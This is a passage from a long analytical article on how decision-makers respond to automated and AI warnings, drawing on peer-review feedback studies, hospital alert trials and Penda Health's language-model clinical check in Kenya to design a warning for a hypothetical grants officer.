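Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the figure doesn't describe the typical revision. Reviewers who revised after feedback also lengthened their reviews by an average of 80 words, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which length biased people's ratings of reviews.

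The feedback had much less effect on what reviewers thought of the papers, with no significant difference in the average change in their scores or in how many papers the conference accepted. That isn't surprising, because nearly all the suggestions were about making reviews clearer or more specific. The system seldom flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, since it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. Accepting a warning would be harder for the officer. A reviewer can add an example to a criticism without admitting that it was unfair, but the officer may have to take a grant away from someone she has already chosen.

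*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 of the reviewers and interviews with nine. In the survey, 78% said they had meant to revise their reviews and 57% said they had done so. The 57% is about twice the rate in the trial, probably because respondents were more engaged than most reviewers. More experienced reviewers were somewhat less likely to revise. They may have been defensive, or their original reviews may have been better, and the survey results fit either explanation.

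Interviewees often said the feedback had improved their reviews but still didn't find it very useful. They had wanted help with the hard part of reviewing, such as judging whether a paper was new, but they got advice on wording, and it came after they had finished. The officer's warning at least concerns the hard part of her job, and if it arrives before the award goes out, she can act on it without going back on a promise.

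People may be more suspicious when an AI advises them about right and wrong. *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in total. Participants trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. They especially distrusted utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total benefit, and they expected AI to give that kind of advice. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human.

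This could be a problem for a hardship fund, because a message favoring the needier applicant may sound like a machine adding up benefits. But participants in these studies were judging an adviser with moral views of its own. An inconsistency warning can leave out such views and show the officer her own sentence and decisions. She might trust that kind of warning more, but these studies didn't test it. What people say about trusting an adviser also doesn't show how they would act on a particular warning.

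### Telling defensive rejection from reasoned rejection

One of the reviewers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed disliked the AI because it was "like a critic", and said he wouldn't go back and revise once he had finished writing. He also rejected one of its suggestions because he thought it made no sense. He had told some authors to add an experiment and explained why, and the AI suggested that he also ask them why they hadn't done it.

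People reject a warning defensively when they dismiss it to protect their self-image or avoid reopening the matter, whatever the warning says. His first complaint is defensive because it would apply to any criticism, however good. His example is a reasoned rejection because it depends on what the suggestion said, and he would not have raised the same objection to a better one. People can have both kinds of motive at once, so an observer should consider whether the reason for a rejection also applies in other cases, not only how annoyed the person sounds.

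Sometimes a single response is impossible to classify because different motives could lead to the same revision. One ICLR reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for one Llama model, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The reviewer may have wanted to know this all along, or may have missed the results and looked for a new question to avoid withdrawing the criticism.

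Herweg and colleagues' classification of violations suggests testing the officer's reason in the same way as an unwritten criterion, by whether she will put it in her note. Suppose she says she chose the man with the boiler because one payment would solve his problem. If she wants to keep the award while still telling applicants that need comes first, she hasn't given a reason she is prepared to stand by in public.

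Leaving a conflict unresolved isn't always defensive, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did so in more than a third of cases, when only a principle about gambles was at stake. Some were probably tired or didn't understand how their choices broke the rule. Others may have thought that the rule was good in general but that this case was an exception they couldn't yet describe. The officer, similarly, may need a few days to say what was special about the man with the boiler.

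An observer can also check whether she followed her reason in her other cases. Suppose one payment would clear the debts of 40 people, and she funded 24 of the 30 with steady jobs but only 3 of the 10 with gaps in their employment. She would then seem to apply the reason mainly when it helps people with steady jobs. If work history made no difference, chance would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time. The files might leave out something relevant, so the observer should ask her about the seven refusals before drawing a conclusion.

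When the fund gives the officer her old files to judge again, it could tell her that a colleague made the decisions. Daish and colleagues cite research in which people saw more bias in decisions when they attributed them to an algorithm than when they knew the decisions were their own. If the officer agrees that a colleague was wrong to pass over the woman with the rent arrears, but defends the identical decision when it has her name on it, the reason she gives probably isn't why she defends it.

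With more data, an observer can check whether she treats good and bad warnings differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck included nonsense rules to make this comparison, and found that the students changed their choices more often for the sensible rules, while the online participants did not. The fund could run a similar test on closed cases, where a false warning wouldn't cause anyone to lose a grant. Someone who rejects nearly all the warnings, both good and bad, is either defensive or not reading them.

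How quickly someone responds to a warning is a poor guide to how carefully they considered it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people took an average of 41 seconds to make their first click when they dropped the rule about mixing gambles, 28 seconds when they changed their choices to fit it, and 27 seconds when they left the conflict alone. A manager who treated quick rejections as thoughtless would have to be equally suspicious of quick agreement. People may also respond quickly because they have already thought about the same objection.

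Even a defensive rejection can be right. She might dismiss the warning about the boiler because she feels insulted, without thinking about the applicants at all, and the man might still be the better choice. Knowing whether she was defensive can help people decide how to word the next warning or whether a colleague should talk to her, but it doesn't show who should have got the grant.

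## When to interrupt, whom to warn and whether to block

The fund can choose how a warning reaches the officer, though it has little control over how she feels when she learns of a conflict. It could use a pop-up or an icon that doesn't interrupt her, and it could warn a colleague too. It could let her click past the warning, require her to explain her decision or block the award. Hospitals have tried all of these approaches.

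The effects of decision support are usually small. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients got that care, so the software would bring the figure to about 45%. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62, but the features the paper examined explained almost none of this variation. In the 30 trials that also counted how many patients reached a health target, such as controlled blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 points.

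### Pop-ups and icons

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of interruption. It took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that don't screen every patient for suicide risk. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, as it was at 8% of visits, the record system chose at random between two ways of suggesting that the clinician ask about suicide risk. At some visits a pop-up appeared. At the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's details, and the clinician could hover over them to open the same pop-up.

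Clinicians decided to screen the patient at 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and at 12 of 307 visits with only the panel (4%). Both showed the same advice once opened, so most of the difference probably comes from whether clinicians looked at it.

However, clinicians who decided to screen did not always record an assessment. Those who had sought out the advice recorded one in 11 of 12 cases, while those who had been interrupted recorded one in 63 of 121. Some of the interrupted clinicians may have asked the patient without writing it down, and others may have agreed to screen just to close the pop-up. Even so, the pop-up led to a recorded assessment at 22% of visits, compared with 4% for the panel.

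Oddly, the same clinics had recorded assessments at 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, when there was no warning. The trial seems to have counted only assessments that followed a decision made through the alert, so it may have missed some. But the same clinicians got both versions, and automation bias may have led them to take the absence of a pop-up as a sign that the patient was fine.

The trial can't show whether the screening helped anyone, because no patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the following month. The 71 clinicians also saw only about four pop-ups each in six months, whereas the New York clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study got thousands of alerts a year. Pop-ups that work when they are rare may not work when clinicians get that many.

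*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) tracked an alert that reminded staff at seven cancer clinics in North Carolina to ask patients about smoking. The alert popped up when someone opened the patient's chart and also appeared in a general list of alerts. Staff marked the task as done at 2,817 of 5,121 visits, and they used the pop-up about 85% of the time. That figure overstates the pop-up's advantage over the list, since staff who had dealt with the pop-up had no reason to look at the list.

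These clinics provide better evidence about the drawbacks of interrupting people. A postponed alert came back after ten minutes or whenever someone reopened the chart, so staff who postponed it spent 52 seconds per visit doing so, about as long as the 53 seconds spent by staff who completed it. At one clinic, the alert appeared nearly 13 times for each time someone completed it. Staff marked the screening as done at 55% of visits, but the answers were in the record at only 32%. In some clinics, other workers were supposed to fill in the answers, so the staff clicked "done" without entering them.

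Timing made a large difference too. Physicians on the research team sorted the visits by whether staff would normally ask about smoking. Staff completed the alert at 63% of visits where the question was normal, such as a first consultation, and at 3.5% of the others, such as a trip to the lab. The question was equally important at both kinds of visit, but nobody at the lab could do much about the answer.

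### Sorting warnings by severity

An organisation that can't interrupt people about everything has to rank its warnings, which hospitals call tiering. Alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations interrupt the doctor or block the order, and those about less dangerous combinations are less prominent.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared the records of two hospitals, only one of which tiered its alerts by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, a later paper that summarises the results, reports that doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

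A rate of 100% is suspicious because people refuse some of almost any advice they are free to refuse. The top tier probably left doctors little choice. If so, the comparison shows that a block stops people, but gives little evidence about whether doctors pay more attention to warnings graded as severe. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways, which a study of past records can't rule out.

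Labelling an alert as severe doesn't seem to achieve much on its own. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software graded "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Half the alerts were for a single combination of two types of blood thinner. The software also searched too long a period for overlapping prescriptions and didn't use patient data, such as heart measurements, that would show whether the danger was real. The grade apparently reflected how bad the interaction could be in general, which is of limited use to a doctor treating a particular patient.

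Experts also grade severity in different ways. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares three drug-interaction databases. It still recommends tiers, but calls for a universal classification system first.

The grants fund could grade warnings by how clearly a decision conflicts with the officer's note. It could use a pop-up for awards that conflict with every reading of the note, like the bus driver's in February, and put the other warnings in a list for her to read when she likes. (An AI tool in Kenyan clinics, described in the next section, grades its advice green, yellow or red.) The Vanderbilt trial suggests she will rarely open the list, so the fund should use it only for warnings she can safely miss.

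### Blocking the decision

Warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, can cause serious bleeding when a patient takes both. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania, who led the best-known trial of blocking, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The case for a hard stop was therefore as strong for this alert as for any other.

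Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber and recommended against the combination. The nearly hard stop blocked the order, but a prescriber could get round it by contacting the pharmacist directly, or by entering a particular kind of pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic and certifying that the patient still had it (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*).

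The researchers counted a block or alert as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%) and after 20 of 148 alerts in the other group (13.5%). But six months in, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients who needed one of the drugs had got it late, delays that the researchers would presumably have counted as successes.

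The block caused harm by leaving the patient with no drug unless someone took a further step. When a doctor ignores an ordinary alert, the order is still placed, but if a doctor is blocked and then called away, there is no order and nothing on the ward shows that a prescription is missing. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, reports that some patients waited up to three days because the prescriber got distracted. It is unclear how much they suffered. Penn Medicine wrote that the delays harmed nobody, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that "putting it in place actually hurt people".

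The ethics board had at first refused to approve the trial for the opposite reason, because its members thought the block would so obviously work that it would be wrong to deny it to the control group. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reasons, such as treating people with HIV.

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors had to phone the hospital pharmacist for that day's password before they could prescribe two drugs whose official leaflets warned against the combination. They then had to pick a reason from a list. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found that over a year doctors went ahead in 111 of 170 cases (65%) and cancelled the order in the other 59.

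So most doctors will make a phone call when they think they are right. Having to call still leaves the decision with them, and Nasuhara and colleagues found no incident caused by the drug combinations in the patients' records, although with only 111 cases the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the 59 cancelled orders the doctors would have cancelled after an ordinary pop-up, or how many of those patients would have been better off with both drugs.

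The alerts at Hokkaido mostly wasted doctors' time. The log held 1,449 alerts for those 170 cases, partly because when the same patients came back, the doctor had to get a new password for a combination that a pharmacist had already discussed. Some doctors also thought the "cancel" button would dismiss the alert, but it cancelled their order and they had to start again.

### A warning that blocked nothing

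Ethics boards considered an alert that only informs people, without blocking them, safe enough to test without patients' consent at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trial, reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomised 6,030 patients whose blood tests showed a sudden drop in kidney function. For half of them, everyone with authority to order treatment saw a pop-up about the drop each time they opened the chart, until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. The pop-up linked to some low-risk tests but gave no advice specific to the patient.

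Overall, the alerts made no difference to how many patients got worse, needed dialysis or died within two weeks (21.3% with alerts and 20.9% without). But at the two hospitals that didn't train doctors, 59 of 379 patients (15.6%) died in the group with alerts, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) in the group without them.

Wilson and colleagues looked for a mechanism but didn't find one. They had suspected that the alerts led doctors to give too much fluid, but adjusting for fluids didn't change the result. Neither did adjusting for drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important care or pushed them to act unnecessarily, perhaps for fear of being sued. Teaching hospitals may have had more staff to catch the resulting mistakes.

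Chance could also explain the result. Wilson and colleagues think this unlikely, because a difference this large would rarely arise by luck and the death rate without alerts matched the hospitals' rate from two years before. They had also planned to compare hospitals, though not to group them by teaching status. But across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% both with and without alerts. Anyone who believes that the alerts killed people at two hospitals therefore has to explain why a slightly smaller share of patients died with alerts at the other four (7.9% against 9.0%). The result is a good reason to test messages that look harmless, but a poor basis for predicting where they will do harm.

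Later evidence on kidney alerts is more encouraging about some outcomes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but fewer patients' kidneys got worse, and more patients had dialysis. The results seem to depend on study design. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten earlier nonrandomised trials reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomised ones had less favourable results that suggested possible harm.

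The content of the warning may also matter. Wilson's group later tested alerts that appeared only when a patient with a kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that in a randomised trial with more than 5,000 participants, these alerts led clinicians to stop more of the risky drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better. A doctor who learns that a patient with failing kidneys is on a particular painkiller can simply decide whether to stop it, but one who learns only that the kidneys are failing has to work out what to do, and may do something useless.

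### Asking for a reason

Many hospitals ask people to give a reason when they override a warning, which is stricter than a pop-up they can click away but less strict than a block. Roshanov and colleagues compared the features of systems in 162 randomised trials and found that those requiring a reason for an override were far more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 11.23 (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). If a system had a 50% chance of success without the requirement, the odds ratio implies a 92% chance with it, and the confidence interval implies a range of 66% to 98%.

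The trials compared whole systems with no system, though, so they did not randomly assign the requirement to give a reason. Hospitals that asked for reasons may have done so only for carefully chosen alerts. The same analysis found that a system was more likely to succeed when its own developers ran the trial, which shows that other differences between trials could have affected the results. Kwan and colleagues found a smaller advantage of 4.8 percentage points (0.1 to 9.6) for systems that required a reason, but it did not remain in their final model, which considered several features together.

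A bigger problem is that both analyses count a system as successful mainly when clinicians do what it recommends. If clinicians accept a recommendation to avoid typing an explanation for rejecting it, the system scores better whether or not the recommendation was right. Roshanov and colleagues raise this danger themselves and give Strom's trial as their example.

People can also satisfy the requirement to give a reason without thinking. At a Saudi hospital, Alanazi and colleagues found that the most common reason for an override was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27%). Both are good reasons if the clinician follows through, but Slight and colleagues found in Boston that clinicians often don't monitor as promised. At Hokkaido, nearly all the doctors chose "others" right after phoning a pharmacist about the problem they were supposed to explain.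 They may well have had good reasons that weren't on the list, but nobody recorded them.

A menu of reasons makes it easy for doctors to pick one just to get past the alert. The first few options are always acceptable, the same ones work for every patient, and no one checks later whether the doctor did what the option promised. Requiring a reason then takes a second or two per alert and produces records that look like explanations but may not be. In the Vanderbilt trial, comments were optional, and clinicians typed them at only 40 of 596 visits. Those comments were mostly informative, recording, for example, whether the clinician had asked about suicide and what the patient answered.

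### Telling somebody else

A warning can also go to someone other than the person making the decision. In the Philadelphia trial, a pharmacist's phone call changed far fewer orders than the block did, but with no reported delays in patients getting a drug. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of "very severe" alerts, pharmacists later reviewed some of the overrides. They made a recommendation in 3.2% of those they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, despite having dismissed the software's warnings. This shows that someone can filter warnings after the decision, without interrupting prescribers whose overrides were fine. It doesn't show that people prefer to hear criticism from a human, because the pharmacists had picked out the few cases worth raising and could discuss the patient.

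Warnings could also go to the patient. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems were more likely to succeed if they advised patients as well as clinicians (odds ratio 2.77, interval 1.07 to 7.17), possibly because patients then asked about their own care. A grants office could similarly tell the woman with the rent arrears that the officer's note seems to favour her. She has the strongest motive to object, but she would also learn about another applicant's circumstances, and a mistaken warning would raise her hopes for nothing.

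Two projects come closer to the officer's situation, because they dealt with unequal treatment. ACCURE, a trial at five American cancer centres, aimed to close a gap in treatment for early-stage lung cancer, which doctors can often cure. Black patients had been getting curative treatment less often than white patients. The centres used patients' records to raise an alert in real time when someone missed an appointment or a step in their care. A specially trained nurse, called a navigator, helped patients overcome obstacles to care. The clinical teams also received regular figures on how many of their Black and white patients had completed treatment. Among the patients who took part, treatment rates rose for both groups and the gap disappeared.

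The alerts alone may have contributed very little to this. Every participant got all three components, so the trial can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the nurse who acted on it, or from that of doctors knowing that someone was tracking the numbers. The main comparison was with earlier patients, and people who agree to join a trial may be more likely to go through with treatment anyway. Still, each alert was about a patient who had fallen out of contact, and the figures about race described a whole team over many months, so no part of the design depended on a doctor reading a message about his own bias while deciding.

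Hospital patients can develop dangerous blood clots, and clinicians at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore often failed to prescribe the right prevention. The share of patients who were prescribed appropriate prevention also differed between groups, including by race among trauma patients. The hospital then required clinicians to complete a short checklist of each patient's risks, after which the software recommended a treatment. The share rose, and the researchers no longer found those gaps.

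This was a before-and-after comparison, a design that made kidney alerts look better than randomised trials did. It can't separate the effects of the checklist, the recommendation and the fact that clinicians couldn't skip the form. The approach is still attractive, because clinicians had to consider the same questions about every patient but could disagree with the recommendation. It also avoided accusing anyone, because the software didn't have to identify whose prescribing had been unequal.

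### A warning for the grants officer

Suppose it is February again, and the officer has just chosen the bus driver over the cleaner. A message built on this evidence might look like this:

> In your January note, you gave need the most weight. You scored the cleaner 8 for need and 6 for prospects, and the bus driver 5 and 8. On those scores, the bus driver comes first only if prospects count for more than need. You may have a reason that the scores don't reflect.
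>
> Keep this award · Change this award · Edit my note · Decide later
>
> Unless you change it, the award will go to the bus driver at noon on Thursday.

The message appears as a pop-up, because hardly anyone at Vanderbilt opened the version that didn't pop up. It appears once, after she has made her choice and before anyone has told the applicants. If it appeared whenever she opened the file, as the kidney alerts did, she would see it even when she only wanted to check a phone number. If she picks "Decide later", it stays at the top of her list until Thursday. It doesn't return every ten minutes, because that made postponing the tobacco alert as much work as dealing with it.

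The last line is there because of the four patients in Philadelphia. Any warning that holds up a decision needs a rule for what happens if the person gets called away, because for someone facing eviction a forgotten award could be worse than an inconsistent one. Here, her own decision stands unless she changes it. The fund should record such cases as unanswered, not as considered refusals. It should also track how long the awards take, which its lawyers and managers may not think to do for a message that doesn't block anything.

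The message mentions only two applicants and one sentence she wrote. The kidney alert that announced a general problem achieved little, and the later one about a specific drug did better. So the message doesn't say that she has been hard on people with gaps in their employment, even if the system has detected this pattern. One award isn't enough to show that, and she couldn't do anything about it by Thursday. Figures on such patterns belong in a report to the whole office every few months, as in ACCURE, with someone responsible for following them up.

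The message includes her scores so that she can check the claim in a few seconds. It also links to the two files and to earlier awards, including ones in which she did put need first, because showing only the awards that fit the accusation would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

Each button does what its label says, and she can do everything from the same screen. Kwan and colleagues found that systems' effects were 4.4 percentage points larger when users could carry out the recommended action within the system. That is a reason to make keeping the award and editing the note as easy as changing the award, because otherwise convenience will push her towards changing it.

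Whether she keeps the award or changes it, she has to write one sentence explaining why, with no menu of reasons to choose from. Hospitals usually ask for a reason only from people who reject a warning, which makes it easier to give in. Asking in both cases takes her a little more time but removes that bias, and it may catch times when she is about to drop a good decision because a warning appeared. If she writes that she will help the cleaner from next month's budget, the system puts a reminder in her calendar, because so few of the Boston doctors remembered to monitor their patients.

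She doesn't need anyone's approval. Once a month, a colleague reads a sample of the awards she kept and a sample of those she changed, and talks to her about the few that seem wrong, much as the pharmacists did with overrides. Before any of this, every officer scores every applicant on the same short list of questions, as at Johns Hopkins. This could prevent some of the conflicts, and the system needs the scores to make comparisons.

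Nobody has tested this combination, and some of its parts conflict. An officer can tolerate having to write a sentence in response to a warning twice a month, but would find it maddening twice a day. If the detector produced many more than two warnings a month, the officer would soon just type "see previous".

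## A language model that warned clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model system called AI Consult since 2024 to check its clinicians' decisions during patient visits. AI Consult is more like the grants officer's system than a drug alert is, because it reads what people write in their own words and comments on their judgment. It is the best-documented system of its kind, with a study of its rollout and a randomised trial.

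Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a year's internship. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, describes a typical warning in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened to it, heard something wrong and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

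### From a button to a background check

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and people rarely ask for help with a mistake they don't know they are making. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that the share of visits in which clinicians clicked the button rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, and Obong'o and colleagues suggest that overconfidence kept use down.

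*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 of these consultations. Clinicians had asked for the advice, but in 62% of the consultations they changed nothing in response. They removed or reduced a risk to the patient after the advice in 22% of the cases where the original notes contained one. They followed at least part of the advice in 58% of the cases where it was harmful.

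Clinicians seem to have followed bad advice more often than good, perhaps partly because keeping a plan is easier than changing it. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly left a mistake uncorrected, for example by endorsing a treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a check that runs at every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The record has separate fields for the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When a clinician finishes typing in one field and moves on, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary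 of clinical guidelines, details of how Penda works and examples of what deserves each grade of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can close it without changing the plan. If the clinician changes something, the check runs again and may return a different colour.

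OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The model flagged that the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and recommended investigating its cause and considering iron tests. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

### What went wrong in testing

Penda first considered running the check at the point when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, which was awkward to take back, so the check now runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field. Even this was too late for clinicians who wrote up their notes after the patient had left the room, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. A warning would also come too late for a grants officer who phones applicants before entering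 her decision.

Another fault produced a loop of pop-ups. If a red alert about the previous field appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, the software treated the click acknowledging it as a sign that the notes were finished, and checked them too. The unfinished notes then triggered another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers fixed the fault so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

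The model also gave too many red alerts at first, especially for details missing from the patient's history. These requests weren't unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required too large a change in how Penda's clinicians worked. Penda rewrote the model's instructions and examples to make it less strict about missing history, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because many later decisions depend on them. Once the system was live, clinicians found more false alerts, including some for missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

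The system became much slower when many clinicians used it at once, which Penda discovered only by sitting with clinicians at every clinic. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. An early design had also shown nothing when the model found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Later versions showed the green tick, so clinicians knew they could move on.

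### Two months of warnings

Korom and colleagues studied the rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025, covering nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians in each clinic to get the warnings. For the rest, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, checking their notes and recording the results without showing them to anyone.

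Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record came back red. The researchers also tracked how many visits "started red", meaning the first check of at least one part came back red.

| | Start of the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| **Started red, warnings shown** | 45% | 35% |
| **Started red, shadow mode** | 45–50% | 45–50% |
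| **Left in red, warnings shown** | 35–40% | 20% |
| **Left in red, shadow mode** | 35–40% | 40% |

In the first month, the warnings made little difference to how many visits ended in red, compared with visits in shadow mode, where clinicians didn't see the warnings. Some visits that start red end without a red alert even in shadow mode, presumably because the clinician fills in the rest of the notes. Without the comparison group, Penda could have credited its warnings with those improvements.

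Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found most of them sound and decided in March to do more to get clinicians to act on them. They appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues and explain the tool's strengths and limits. In training sessions, staff discussed real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Penda also sent each clinician their own "left in red" rate and told them which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by their ranking.

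The rate then fell to 20%, but the study can't show how much each of these steps contributed. Penda had also just made the tool faster and more reliable. OpenAI attributes the poor first month to clinicians not knowing how important the red alerts were. But the alerts didn't always appear in the early weeks, so some of the fall may have come from clinicians seeing more of them.

The fall in visits that started red suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before any warning. They may also have been learning to write notes in a way that avoided red alerts. By the end, their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. More detail can help the next clinician, but it can also turn a red alert green without any change in the patient's care.

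### Fewer errors in the notes, and two deaths

To measure errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had received warnings. After the first month, clinicians with warnings made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without them. The treatment figures imply errors in about 49% of visits with warnings, compared with 57% without. In the first month, clinicians with warnings had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that chance could explain.

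Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than expected by chance, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Such random disagreement usually obscures a real effect rather than creating a false one. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, so a clinician who examined a patient's chest and recorded it would be rated higher than one who did the same exam without recording it. When OpenAI's models rated the notes, the improvements were mostly larger than in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

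Visits also took longer with the warnings, lasting a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without them. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with warnings said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and most patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

Staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study, including two deaths that Penda's reviewers thought might have been preventable. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician was in the comparison group. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs, but it was in shadow mode, so nobody saw them.

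The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when red alerts weren't reliably visible and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues later write that users "ignored critical alerts in some cases", but the evidence doesn't establish that this clinician did so before the infant's death.

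The first death also shows a drawback of shadow mode. Anyone who tests a system this way on urgent decisions should consider having someone read the most serious warnings as they come in, even though acting on them would weaken the comparison.

### The randomised trial

A trial began four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. This time nobody added incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

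The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

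An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, although the raw count of failures was slightly higher with it. The two results can differ because the adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, and some clinics had far more patients in one group. In Kawangware, for instance, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported is an uncertain estimate of the tool's effect based on the adjusted odds, and the number of failures did not fall.

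The notes did improve, according to six Kenyan family physicians who judged 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that they contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Visits took about 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes in the rollout study may be avoidable.

### What "justified" measured

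The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

It would be easy to read that last figure as the share of overrides that were right. In fact, the reviewers judged every response, including those of clinicians who did what the alert recommended. A flow chart from Agweyu and colleagues makes it possible to separate them:

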